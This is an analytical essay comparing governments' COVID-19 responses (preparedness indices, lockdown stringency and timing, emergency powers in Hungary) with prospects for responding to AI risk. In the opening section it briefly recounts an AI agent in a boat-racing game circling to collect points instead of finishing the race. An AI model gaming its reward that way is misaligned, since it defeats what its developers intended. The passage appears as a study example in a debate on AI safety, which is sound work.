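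The first was that AI would present fewer new problems. Shah supposed that in past epidemics a country that ran out of masks could buy them from one without an outbreak, but in 2020 that no longer worked. For AI, he was considering the last couple of years before a point of no return, when people would already have experience with quite powerful systems. A misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, would be far more harmful if it were more powerful. But he expected the underlying causes of misalignment, which researchers need to fix, to stay much the same.

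Shah's second reason was the time available to respond. Most institutions took about two months to act on COVID-19, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for a virus but would be more than fast enough if an AI takeoff left several years for the important decisions.

Shah also thought that people can prevent AI failures. They can make pandemics less likely but can't rule them out with current technology, so much of the work is limiting the damage. With AI, developers choose whether to deploy a system, and they can study failures in weak systems and fix the causes before building strong ones. Shah said he would be pessimistic too if the plan were to notice a powerful system failing and then mobilise governments against it.

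Krakovna disputed parts of this. She argued that anyone who expected a respiratory pandemic could have predicted a shortage of protective equipment, so the problem was hardly new. She added that governments could also do more to prevent pandemics by reducing contact with wild animals that carry viruses and tightening laboratory safety.

After another reader objected that governments had failed at simple, well-understood tasks, Shah added a note to his comment conceding that novelty could not explain away the failure. He thought mass institutional failure was quite likely, and that complete suppression of the virus had probably been possible given what was known at the time. He also admitted that AI might never produce the kind of clear crisis that speeds up decisions, and that warning signs might not lead to action on extinction risk in particular.

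Even so, Shah put the chance of extinction in a slow takeoff below 80%, and probably below 50%, because he thought people could agree not to build powerful AI if making it safe turned out to be impossible. He also mentioned a simpler argument, that people had reduced COVID-19 deaths to a fraction of what they might have been, so by analogy they would avert the worst effects of AI. He did not believe this argument himself, but offered it as an answer to people who treat every failure of 2020 as a sign that we will fail with AI.

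Shah's argument about prevention requires weak systems to fail in the same ways as strong ones. One reader doubted this, arguing that an AI might learn to value humans and then discover that humans are made of atoms, and that it is unclear what it would value after that. Shah replied that this would either not be a problem or would show up first in systems less general than people. He also discussed an AI trained to score points in a boat-racing game, which went in circles collecting turbo boosts instead of finishing the race. The narrow lesson is that one level of one game had a fault, and a society that learned only such small lessons would be in trouble. The broadest lesson is that AI systems sometimes fail to benefit people, and solving that would solve the whole problem. Shah did not see how to settle which lesson people would learn.

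The argument about time is weaker than it looks, because governments reacted in two months only if we count from January 2020. If we count from SARS in 2003, they had about 17 years, and most still failed to stockpile masks. They acted within two months because hospitals were filling, and Shah himself doubts that AI will bring a comparable moment. Without that alarm, a government could waste several years that would otherwise be plenty of time to respond.

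### Windows for policy

Krakovna and Shah argue about whether institutions would react well, without asking why some shocks lead to good policy and others do not. The political scientist John Kingdon proposed an answer in the 1980s. In his model, three separate streams have to meet before policy changes much:

- **Problems.** A disaster, a shocking statistic or an obvious failure makes an issue impossible to ignore.
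- **Policies.** Experts have already worked out a solution that looks practical and affordable.
- **Politics.** The public mood, a new government or powerful interest groups favour action.

When all three come together, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly, but someone still has to use it. Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs. They keep a favoured solution ready, wait for a problem to attach it to, and persuade decision-makers that the two belong together.

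OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 opened a small window of this kind. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Researchers signed open letters about the risks, legislators amended the European Union's draft AI Act, and several countries founded AI safety institutes. But political conditions did not favour binding international rules, and Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park ended in a declaration without legal force.

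Kingdon's model also helps explain the lockdowns. By mid-March 2020 the problem was undeniable and the public was frightened, but few governments had their own plan. Wuhan's lockdown was one they could copy. Governments in a hurry take what is available, whether or not it is the best choice, which is another reason for Barnett's fear of hasty AI rules.

### Which crises led to international rules

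The table compares six crises that writers on AI often cite.

| Crisis | Did the harm cross borders? | Who could coordinate? | What remedy was ready? | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Hardly | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Changes to American rules | Voluntary safety reviews |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | UN Environment Programme | Substitutes for the harmful chemicals | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
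| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | IAEA | Experts who could draft treaties | Two binding conventions within five months |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Yes | Central banks, finance ministries, the G20 | Emergency lending and bank guarantees | Financial Stability Board, Basel III bank rules |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Yes | No body with authority | A software update two months old | Very little |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | WHO, without powers of enforcement | No vaccine for most of the first year | A pandemic agreement in 2025, also without enforcement |

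The two nuclear accidents make the clearest contrast. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania released very little radiation and caused no immediate deaths, although around 140,000 people fled. It exposed faults that the United States could correct alone, so other countries studied the accident but did not negotiate any agreements over it. Chernobyl spread fallout across Europe, and the Soviet Union admitted to an accident only after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. States then needed a rule requiring them to warn their neighbours. The IAEA could draft one quickly, and both sides in the Cold War were already members.

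Three Mile Island still proved useful because it led the American nuclear industry to found an institute whose inspectors compared plants and put pressure on the worst performers. Operators around the world copied the model after Chernobyl. A warning shot that changes little at the time can therefore produce a solution that is ready when the next one comes.

Preparation mattered even more in protecting the ozone layer. Two chemists had described the danger in 1974, and manufacturers successfully lobbied against regulation for about ten years. By the time scientists found the hole over Antarctica in 1985, the UN's environment agency had the framework for a treaty. The chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes and came to favour a worldwide phase-out. President Reagan's administration, which generally disliked regulation, then pushed for a strong agreement. If scientists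 had found the hole in 1975, governments would probably have done much less about it.

Together, these cases suggest five conditions for an international agreement after a shock: a trusted body that can bring states together, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, compatible political interests, and a remedy that governments can adopt quickly. COVID-19 clearly met only the condition about borders. WHO could bring states together, but governments argued about where the virus came from, and rivalry between the United States and China made cooperation harder.

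In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, the Chatham House researchers Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) arrive at a similar list from the financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19. Their list includes existing institutions, a clear cause and shared losses, which all helped in the financial crisis, as well as authority for experts in the field. They also note that poorer countries had little say in the financial rules that followed the crisis.

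WannaCry was malicious software that locked people's files and demanded payment. Within a day it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries, and it cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. An independent researcher stopped it that evening by buying an internet domain name. Britain had recently set up a National Cyber Security Centre, whose technical expertise gave it enough authority to coordinate the response. The government later centralised its handling of such attacks. Wilkinson and colleagues find that little changed abroad because no international institution had jurisdiction.

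Recommended preparations for an AI crisis include drafting treaties in advance, agreeing on limits that would trigger emergency procedures, and giving AI safety institutes a formal role during one. Governments and companies would also need tested ways to shut down a model. One precedent for drafting a treaty early is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of greenhouse gases. American officials had a full draft ready years before other countries were willing to agree to it.

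These lists are easier to apply after a crisis than before one. In 2020 WHO had a treaty and decades of experience, so someone checking for institutions in 2019 would have counted that condition as met. The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA still existed, yet states agreed only on a non-binding action plan. The cases support the claim that preparation helps, but they are too few and too open to interpretation to show that it decides the outcome.

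### Countries that had prepared

More evidence on preparation comes from within individual countries. South Korea changed its laws after an outbreak of MERS killed 38 people there in 2015. The changes let health officials trace contacts through phone and payment records and let regulators approve tests quickly in an emergency. Regulators approved the first commercial COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020, at the start of a month that most other governments wasted. Taiwan had set up a national command centre for epidemics after SARS.

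Vietnam reused many of its SARS measures against COVID-19, according to Naked Capitalism's *Why Don't We Study Countries That Have Had COVID-19 Success?* (2020). WHO had declared Vietnam the first country free of SARS in 2003.

All three stopped the virus early, which fits the view that preparation decides. Their success also qualifies Krakovna's claim about learning from experience, because the lessons of SARS did transfer, but mainly in places that had suffered from SARS or MERS. Preparation had limits there too, since Bollyky and colleagues found that up to September 2021, Taiwan and Vietnam prevented infections well but had high death rates among people who caught the virus.

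Three countries with recent experience of dangerous epidemics could have done well for reasons other than preparedness, such as public fear of a familiar threat. A broader test needs a measure of preparedness for many countries. The best known is the Global Health Security Index, which scores 195 countries from 0 to 100. It covers their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, the strength of their health systems, their compliance with international norms, and wider political and social risks. TIME reported that the index first appeared on 24 October 2019, 45 days before the first suspected case of COVID-19. The United States ranked first and Britain second.

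By June 2020 both were among the countries with the most deaths. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that neither the index nor a similar WHO assessment correlated with how fast countries detected the virus or how many people died. Other early studies found more deaths in better-prepared countries.

Timing partly explains why countries that scored higher on preparedness seemed to fare worse. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among Britain and the major European Union countries, those with higher scores had more deaths per person early in the pandemic, with a correlation of 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. By the end of 2020 the relationship had vanished, and by July 2021 it had reversed to −0.55. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether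 highly developed countries fared worse*, attribute the paradox largely to misclassified deaths, older populations and epidemics that started earlier in developed countries.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for under-reporting and age in 183 countries. They used excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, and compared them with the number each country would have had if people of every age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate:

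*mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected at American rates for each age group*

Suppose two countries each have 10,000 excess deaths. The first has an old population and would have had 20,000 at American rates, so its ratio is 0.5. The second has a young population and would have had only 4,000, so its ratio is 2.5, which is five times worse after adjusting for age.

Preparedness had no clear relationship with excess deaths before the age adjustment (a correlation of 0.11), but after it, better-prepared countries tended to have fewer (−0.39). When national income was also taken into account, each 5 extra points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. Assuming that preparedness was the cause, a score 20 points higher would mean about 8,400 fewer deaths in a country that would expect 10,000 at American rates.

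There are reasons for caution. The result disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used estimates of excess deaths from WHO or *The Economist* instead of their main source, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). They argue that the alternatives rely too heavily on officially reported deaths. But IHME also uses a statistical model to fill gaps in the records, and its estimates are hard to check in countries that don't count deaths. According to the GHS Index website, some of the researchers came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the organisations that publish the index.

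Among 145 non-island countries and territories, higher scores went with lower age-adjusted excess mortality (correlation −0.53), but among 49 islands there was no significant relationship. Many islands have low scores but could close their borders.

Wealth may explain much of the rest. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covers 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Across all of them, countries with higher preparedness scores had lower excess mortality in the first two years. Within the advanced and emerging economies taken separately, the relationship was weaker and in most years no longer significant. Advanced economies scored about 10 points higher on average and also had fewer excess deaths, so the index may partly have measured how rich and well run a country was. But splitting 59 countries into two groups leaves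 few in each, so a modest benefit from preparedness could easily go undetected.

### Trust, and using what a country has

Bollyky and colleagues also used IHME data and allowed for age and under-reporting, but their large comparison found no meaningful benefit from preparedness. Unlike Ledesma's, it looked separately at how many people caught the virus by September 2021 and what share of them died. They first adjusted infection rates for things governments can't easily control, such as season, altitude and population density, and adjusted death rates mainly for age and health. They then tested 28 features of each country one at a time. At the usual 5% threshold, that many tests would produce one or two false positives by chance, so they used a much stricter threshold of 0.18%.

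Neither the preparedness scores nor measures of health-care capacity were clearly associated with fewer infections, but trust was. Infections were lower in countries where more people said that most people can be trusted, and in countries with more trust in government and less corruption. If the links were causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in other people would have reduced infections worldwide by about 40%. Doing the same for trust in government would have reduced them by about 13%. Trust was not associated with the share of infected people who died.

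The study can't show that trust was the cause. Low trust in other people often goes with inequality and corruption, and about 60% of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained. But trust could plausibly have helped, since people are more willing to accept restrictions if they expect others to do the same. High-trust countries also vaccinated more people. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* found lower mortality where social trust was higher. This supports Martin's guess that high-trust societies would do better.

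Ledesma also found that the mortality ratio correlated more strongly with government effectiveness (−0.60) and public confidence in government (−0.37) than with having a national emergency plan (−0.23) or practising it (−0.12). Bollyky, by contrast, found no significant link between government effectiveness and infections. But neither study gives much reason to think that a written plan is enough without a capable government and a public that trusts it.

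The United States had a plan and a huge network of good laboratories, but it was slow to use the laboratories for testing, and the virus spread unnoticed in the meantime. Nuzzo and Ledesma, who think preparedness generally reduced deaths, call the country a clear outlier among well-prepared nations. They also point to weaknesses that its top ranking hid, including the loss of more than 55,000 jobs in local health departments and a rank of 175th in the world for access to health care.

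Public trust may matter less for AI than it did for COVID-19 in 2020, because a halt to training would mainly affect companies. Governments' ability to check what AI companies are doing would matter more, and preparation for that has been limited. When Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues estimate is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week.

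## How strict the lockdowns were and how late they came

Martin claims that people react late but strongly, and researchers have tried to measure both the delay and the strength. The standard source for strength is the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, a database that Thomas Hale and colleagues described in *A global panel database of pandemic policies* (2021). According to *HIV policy legacies, pandemic preparedness and policy effort to address COVID-19*, more than a hundred Oxford students and staff searched news reports and government announcements for each country's rules and turned them into numbers. Hale and colleagues' working paper, *Variation in Government Responses to COVID-19* (2022), had reached its thirteenth version by March 2022.

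### The Stringency Index

The tracker's Stringency Index gives each country a score from 0 to 100 for each day. It is the average of nine sub-scores, which Our World in Data's *What is the COVID-19 Stringency Index?* (2021) lists in plain words. Coders place each kind of rule on a short scale. For schools, 0 means no measures, 1 means advice to close, 2 means compulsory closure of some levels, such as secondary schools, and 3 means compulsory closure of all. If a rule covers only part of the country, they take off half a point:

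*sub-score = 100 × (level − ½ if the rule is only local) ÷ highest possible level*

*Stringency Index = sum of the nine sub-scores ÷ 9*

The half-point deduction does not apply to international travel or to a level of 0. The table gives Britain's score for 26 March 2020, the day its lockdown became law in England.

| Measure | Britain's rule | Level | Sub-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | Closed to most pupils | 3 of 3 | 100 |
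| Workplaces | Only essential ones open | 3 of 3 | 100 |
| Public events | Banned | 2 of 2 | 100 |
| Gatherings | No more than two people | 4 of 4 | 100 |
| Public transport | Reduced services | 1 of 2 | 50 |
| Staying at home | Compulsory, except for exercise, shopping and essential trips | 2 of 3 | 66.7 |
| Movement within the country | Restricted | 2 of 2 | 100 |
| International travel | No controls on arrivals | 0 of 4 | 0 |
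| Public information | National campaign | 2 of 2 | 100 |

The nine sub-scores add up to 716.7, for an average of 79.6. Closing the borders completely would have raised Britain's score to 90.7 without changing daily life for most people. A poster campaign counts as much as closing every school. The index is therefore useful for showing large changes but unreliable for ranking countries a few points apart.

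The index's biggest gap is that it covers only the rules themselves, so a stay-at-home order scores the same whether or not the police enforce it or people obey it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that ministers confused the public about which restrictions were advice and which were law, and that this made some of them practically impossible to enforce. These problems did not lower Britain's score. The index also leaves out income support, which affects whether people can afford to stay at home and which the tracker records separately.

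National scores can also mislead because they are based on the strictest rule anywhere in the country, minus half a point if that rule doesn't apply nationwide. A country with one locked-down province can score almost as high as a country that is entirely locked down.

### Seven countries compared

The table shows each country's rounded tracker scores, the date of its first major lockdown, and the deaths it had reported by then. The first-wave scores are for mid-April 2020, except for China, where the first wave peaked in February. The Oxford team revised some old entries, so other publications may give slightly different figures.

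| Country | First major lockdown, 2020 | Reported deaths by then | Score in first wave | Score in mid-January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23 January (Wuhan) | 25 | about 80 | about 80 |
| Italy | 9 March | 463 | 94 | about 80 |
| United States | 19 March (California) | about 200 | 73 | 72 |
| United Kingdom | 23 March | 335 | 80 | 88 |
| India | 25 March | about 10 | 100 | about 70 |
| New Zealand | 25 March | 0 | 96 | 22 |
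| Sweden | None | – | 65 | about 70 |

Britain, India and New Zealand locked down within three days of each other, two months after Wuhan, but Britain acted later in its epidemic than New Zealand did. Britain had already recorded more than 300 deaths, and New Zealand none. New Zealand spent just under five weeks at its strictest level. By January 2021, its stringency score of 22 came entirely from closed borders and public information, while Britain was in its third lockdown.

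An early, strict lockdown did not guarantee that a country would avoid a severe outbreak later. India's rules scored the maximum on the index early in its epidemic, yet the country suffered one of the worst waves of the pandemic when the Delta variant spread in spring 2021. The lockdown had delayed infections, but the virus was still present when India relaxed the rules.

Britain's score rose from 80 in the first lockdown to 88 in that of January 2021 only because it banned travellers from certain countries. The other eight sub-scores were the same in both lockdowns. China's score that month reflects strict local lockdowns, mainly in Hebei province, while most Chinese people were living fairly normally. The American score also reflects the strictest states, although eight states never issued a general stay-at-home order.

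Sweden is the country that people cite most often as having refused to lock down. *The COVID-19 pandemic and the timing of government response* compares it with its neighbours at two-week intervals. (The paper calls its figures the tracker's overall response index, but they match the values that the nine-measure formula produces.)

| Date in 2020 | Sweden | Denmark | Finland | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
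| 16 March | 22 | 66 | 57 | 60 |
| 31 March | 54 | 72 | 68 | 80 |
| 15 April | 65 | 69 | 63 | 80 |

By mid-April Sweden scored slightly higher than Finland for strictness, so on this measure it differed from its neighbours mainly in how long it took to impose restrictions. By the end of June it had about five times as many COVID-19 deaths per person as Denmark, and roughly ten times as many as Finland or Norway. The delay is a plausible cause, but four countries are too few to be sure. The virus may have been more widespread in Sweden before any of the four governments acted, and over the whole pandemic Sweden's excess mortality was low by European standards.

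### How strictness faded, and the end of zero-COVID

Most governments relaxed their rules in the summer of 2020, tightened them again that winter and dropped most of them during 2022. Later rounds were often weaker. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, estimated that R in England was 0.68 midway through the first lockdown and 0.88 midway through the second, in November 2020, when schools stayed open. They calculated that without the immunity people had acquired in the first wave, the second lockdown would have left R at 1.05. With R above 1, the lockdown would probably not have stopped the epidemic by itself.

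China's "zero-COVID" policy, by contrast, aimed to stamp out every outbreak through mass testing, compulsory quarantine and local lockdowns. This worked well against the early variants, but Omicron spread so easily that the lockdowns had to become larger and more frequent. In spring 2022 most of Shanghai's 25 million people spent about two months confined to their homes or housing compounds.

On 24 November 2022, a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi, in western China, killed ten people. Many people believed that lockdown barriers had hindered the escape or the rescue, which officials denied. Protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, where demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper to mock the censors. On 7 December the government dropped most of its zero-COVID policy. It is unclear how much the protests influenced this decision, because officials had already loosened some rules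 on 11 November, the economy was suffering, and several cities were losing control of their outbreaks.

The government had not used the time well. Fewer than half of people over 80 had received a booster dose, and winter was beginning. Hong Xiao and colleagues, in *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (2023), estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in two months. That is about 0.13% of China's population, well below Britain's 0.35% for the whole pandemic, though the two figures come from different kinds of count. Holding the virus back until there were vaccines and a milder variant probably saved a great many lives, but a planned exit would have saved more.

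China does not fit Martin's theory well. He expected a strong reaction to fade once the danger no longer seemed imminent. China's reaction lasted almost three years while few people were dying, because the state enforced it, and then ended abruptly just as the danger arrived.

### The weeks after the alarm

When WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, its expert committee thought it was "still possible to interrupt virus spread" if countries found cases early, isolated them and traced their contacts. By then, China had reported 170 deaths and more than 20,000 confirmed or suspected cases. The virus was spreading from person to person in at least four other countries.

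The rules for raising the alarm caused part of the delay that followed. News of an outbreak travels almost instantly, but the treaty behind WHO's emergency declarations requires states and WHO to verify reports in steps and sets a high bar for declaring an emergency. WHO warned that the virus might spread between people but did not tell countries to assume that it did. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response argues that governments should act as though any new respiratory disease spreads between people until evidence shows otherwise. This would lead to more false alarms.

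The Panel also reviewed the policies of 28 countries, chosen to include the best, worst and middling death rates. A few governments acted before they had a confirmed case. They used the time to learn from other countries, and took Wuhan as evidence that strict measures could stop the virus. China, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam all followed what the Panel calls aggressive containment. In countries that began contact tracing late, there were often too many cases to follow, and officials gave up. By delaying, governments therefore lost some of their milder options. Reviewers who already know which countries did well can easily overrate whatever those countries did, but the point about contact tracing doesn't depend on hindsight, because each tracer can follow only so many cases.

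The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, founded in 2017 to fund vaccines against likely epidemics, acted early. It was backing its first COVID-19 candidates by 20 January 2020, three days before Wuhan locked down, when there were fewer than 600 known cases in the world. It could move quickly because funding vaccine research was already its job and imposed nothing on the public.

In Britain, Prime Minister Boris Johnson skipped five meetings of the government's emergency committee, COBRA, in January and February and did not chair one until early March. In *Liberal fatalism, COVID 19 and the politics of impossibility*, Bacevic and McGoey (2024) think incompetence is too simple an explanation for such delays. They argue that ministers found uncertainty useful, first as a reason for doing little and later as a justification for stricter rules. Much of what ministers called unknowable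 was already documented, including the results of a 2016 exercise in which an imaginary flu pandemic overwhelmed the health service. Bacevic and McGoey accept that nobody can establish the ministers' motives.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry offers a more ordinary explanation. The health department had given misleading assurances that the country was well prepared, and there was too little testing to see how far the virus had spread. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had thought. The government advised people to keep their distance on 16 March and ordered them to stay at home on 23 March. None of the UK's four governments had planned for a lockdown or knew how they would end one. This explanation fits the other countries better, since most of them lost the same month under quite different governments.

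### What one week was worth

The Inquiry's best-known figure, that locking down a week earlier would have prevented 23,000 deaths in England, comes from a model by Knock and colleagues. They divided England into seven regions and simulated how the virus spread between age groups and through care homes and hospitals. They adjusted the model until it reproduced the recorded deaths, hospital admissions, test results and blood surveys. Then they changed the lockdown date and ran the model again.

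| Start of the first lockdown | Deaths in England to 1 July 2020 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900–38,400 |
| As it happened | 48,600 | – |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900–180,700 |

The earlier lockdown might have prevented between about 10,000 and 33,000 deaths. Deaths also rise quickly with delay, and waiting one more week would have added 84,000. The end date mattered much less. Lifting the lockdown two weeks sooner would have added an estimated 9,400 deaths by December, though the range includes zero, and keeping it two weeks longer would have prevented about 8,300.

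In February 2026 Britain's statistics watchdog, the Office for Statistics Regulation, criticised how the Inquiry had used this work. *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* objects to the Inquiry's summary saying that modelling had "established" the figure of 23,000, since every such model rests on assumptions. It also corrects the interpretation of the figure. Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, had confirmed that the simulation moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier as well as the lockdown, so the 23,000 estimates the effect of bringing the whole response forward, not the effect of compulsion.

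The Inquiry's secretary replied the same day in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*. He accepted that "established" was too definitive but stood by Hallett's conclusion, drawn from all the evidence, that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives. The regulator had not disputed that conclusion.

*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* supports this finding with a separate, simpler model, which also moves both the voluntary and the compulsory measures earlier. It estimates that acting one week earlier would have reduced England's confirmed cases by 74% and its deaths by about 34,000 by 1 June 2020. Acting two weeks earlier would have reduced cases by 93%. The two models' estimates of the deaths prevented by acting a week earlier differ by 11,000, which gives some idea of the uncertainty, but both are in the tens of thousands.

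The more serious challenge is that the epidemic may have turned around before the full lockdown. Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, used the dates of deaths and the usual time from infection to death to estimate when the people who died had been infected. His results suggest that fatal infections were already falling before the full lockdown began on 24 March. Knock and colleagues had concluded that only full lockdowns brought R below 1. But their model allowed the trend in transmission to change only on selected dates, most of them dates of policy changes, which made it likely to show policy as the cause. Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, rebuilt the model independently and disputed that conclusion on similar grounds.

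Critics of the lockdowns have used such work against the Inquiry, and UnHerd (2025) published a complaint that the Inquiry had ignored peer-reviewed research on lockdowns and mortality. Wood's result weakens the case for compulsion, but not the case for acting early. If Wood is right, the advice of 16 March and the public's own caution were enough to reverse the epidemic's growth. Taking the same steps a week or two earlier would still have prevented thousands of deaths, and perhaps the lockdown too. Hallett herself says something close to this.

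### How much was law and how much was fear

Researchers could separate the effect of lockdown orders from the effect of fear more directly in America, where neighbouring towns often had different rules. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) used location data from about 45 million mobile phones to count visits to 2.25 million businesses between March and mid-May 2020. Visits were lowest in the week of 12 April, when they were down by 60%.

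Rising deaths both frightened people and led officials to issue stay-at-home orders, so a simple comparison of places with and without orders credits the orders with some of the effect of fear. That comparison suggests the orders cut visits to businesses by about half. Goolsbee and Syverson therefore compared businesses within the same commuting zone, an area where people live and work across local borders. In the Quad Cities, for example, Moline and Rock Island, Illinois, were under a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, just over the border in Iowa, never were. People on both sides had much the same local news and the same outbreak to worry about.

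Visits to shops fell sharply on both sides of boundaries where lockdown orders differed, and the orders accounted for only about 7 percentage points of the 60-point fall. The estimate was almost the same whether one side never had an order or had it earlier than the other. When places lifted their orders, visits rose by only about 5%. People also stayed away more where more of their neighbours had died, and they avoided large, busy shops more than small, quiet ones, as one would expect if they were afraid of infection.

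These results fit Martin's picture of fear as a thermostat, but they have limits. The comparison isolates the effect of stay-at-home orders, and many places without one had still closed their schools and restaurants. An order in Illinois may also have alarmed people in Iowa, in which case the border comparison would miss part of its effect. And the data cover only trips to businesses, while people also catch viruses in other ways.

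Martin's point that modest extra measures can matter a great deal also applies here. Suppose R0 is 3, fear alone brings R down to 1.2, and legal orders lower it further to 0.9. The orders account for only a seventh of the total fall, but without them the epidemic would keep growing. Syverson makes a related argument for restrictions in an article by the business school Chicago Booth. People take care up to the point where the nuisance outweighs their own risk, and they don't fully count the risk to everyone they might infect. Some compulsion can therefore be justified even when most caution is voluntary.

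### How many deaths the lockdowns prevented

The most famous estimate, and the largest, comes from Seth Flaxman and colleagues. They calculated that measures such as lockdowns and school closures had saved about 3.1 million lives in 11 European countries by early May 2020, as reported in Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*. They too worked backwards from deaths to infections, estimated how R had changed, and attributed the changes to the measures in force. They attributed most of the effect to lockdown, which they estimated had reduced transmission by 81%.

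Researchers at Lund University became suspicious of a model used to evaluate lockdowns because of its results for Sweden. The model attributed almost all of the fall in transmission to lockdown in the ten countries that had one. In Sweden, which had none, it attributed the fall to a different measure that had seemed nearly useless everywhere else. "It seemed almost too good to be true," Kristian Soltesz says in Lund University's *Model used to evaluate lockdowns was flawed*. Most countries had introduced their measures within days of each other, so researchers could not tell from the death figures which one had worked. The model would attribute the fall in infections to whichever measure came last before it. Soltesz adds that the measures may well have worked, but he objects to using this model to say how well.

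The 3.1 million figure has a second weakness, because it comes from a comparison with a scenario in which R stays at its starting value unless governments act, and nobody chooses to stay home in response to the news. Given what happened in Iowa, that scenario is unrealistic, and the figure is better read as the combined effect of what governments and the public did.

At the other extreme, *Did Lockdowns Work?* (2023), by the economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke, pooled earlier studies. Using those based on the Stringency Index, it estimated that the average lockdown in Europe and the United States in spring 2020 reduced COVID-19 deaths by about 3%. Studies of individual measures gave an estimate of about 11%. The paper compared lockdowns with a policy based mainly on recommendations, so its estimates exclude most of the effect of voluntary caution, which Flaxman's figure includes.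 Its method can also be criticized because it relies on a small number of studies, and because Stringency Index scores are a crude way to compare countries when many of them reacted at almost the same time.

The British Royal Society's review *COVID-19: examining the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2023) looked mainly at transmission rather than deaths. It found good evidence that distancing rules and stay-at-home orders reduced the spread of the virus, particularly in combination and when infections were still low. This is easier to believe than the claims at either extreme. Lockdowns reduced transmission more than fear alone did, but their separate effect on deaths remains uncertain and probably varied a good deal with when they started.

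### Strict because late

The record supports Martin on the strength of the response. Governments as different as India's, Italy's and New Zealand's scored above 90 on the index, and even Sweden reached 65. In places without stay-at-home orders, the public did most of what an order would have required, so some of the reaction that people attribute to governments was the public's own. The record mostly supports the pessimists on timing. Nearly every government had the same warning on 30 January, but only a minority made serious use of the next five weeks.

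Governments' delay helped to make the lockdowns strict, so the strictness should not be counted as a success separate from the failure to act sooner. Hallett accepts that by 23 March British ministers had no choice but to lock down, and adds that "it was through their own acts and omissions that they had no choice". A high score for strictness in April 2020 is evidence of what a frightened government will do, but it can also be a sign of how much that government had failed to do earlier. Waiting did not protect the economy either. Bacevic and McGoey cite figures showing that Britain's output per person in the second quarter of 2020 was 21.7% lower than a year before, and that the countries with the most deaths tended to have the deepest recessions.

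A government that acted sooner would probably have looked less drastic. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* estimates that starting one week earlier would have shortened England's full lockdown from 69 days to 35.

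## Emergency powers, their limits and their abuse

The Stringency Index measures how strict a government's rules were, but not whether the government had the legal authority to make them. A stay-at-home order suspends freedoms that most constitutions protect, so it needs a legal basis, and in March 2020 many governments had only days to find one. Some declared a state of emergency under their constitution. Others used existing public health laws or asked parliament to pass new ones, and many combined these routes. The choice affected who could overrule the government and how the emergency powers would end.

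### Hungary's state of danger

Hungary's constitution provides for a "state of danger", in which the government can override ordinary laws by decree. Each decree lapses after 15 days unless parliament extends it. Viktor Orbán's government declared a state of danger on 11 March 2020. On 30 March parliament passed Act XII of 2020, which made the 15-day limit meaningless by consenting in advance to every decree the government might issue during the emergency. Only the government could declare the emergency over. Parliament could withdraw its consent, but Orbán's coalition held two thirds of the seats. The Act also suspended by-elections and referendums, and toughened the law against scaremongering.

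In Kettemann and Lachmayer's *Pandemocracy in Europe* (2022), Zoltán Szente and Fruzsina Gárdos-Orosz argue that both steps broke Hungary's constitution. The constitution allowed a state of danger only for natural disasters and industrial accidents, and Hungarian law had never treated an epidemic as either. Parliament also could not give up its duty to review decrees. They accept that the government mostly used its powers for their stated purpose, but some of the 149 emergency decrees it issued by mid-June had little to do with the epidemic. One let the government create special economic zones, which it used to move a large factory's business taxes from the opposition-run town of Göd to a county run by the governing party. Another put a small company, Kartonpack, under state supervision and replaced its directors.

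Hungary's Constitutional Court stayed open but did little to stop this. When opposition members challenged the decree on economic zones, the court declined to rule because the decree had expired. It upheld the new scaremongering offence but limited it to people who knowingly spread falsehoods.

The government ended the state of danger on 18 June 2020, after parliament passed a law asking it to. Another law, with 410 articles, turned some of the emergency measures into ordinary law. It also created a "health crisis situation", in which the government could close shops, ban events and restrict travel for six months at a time, with no limit on renewals. In November the government declared a new state of danger. From 2022 it cited the war in Ukraine, instead of the pandemic, as the reason for emergency rule.

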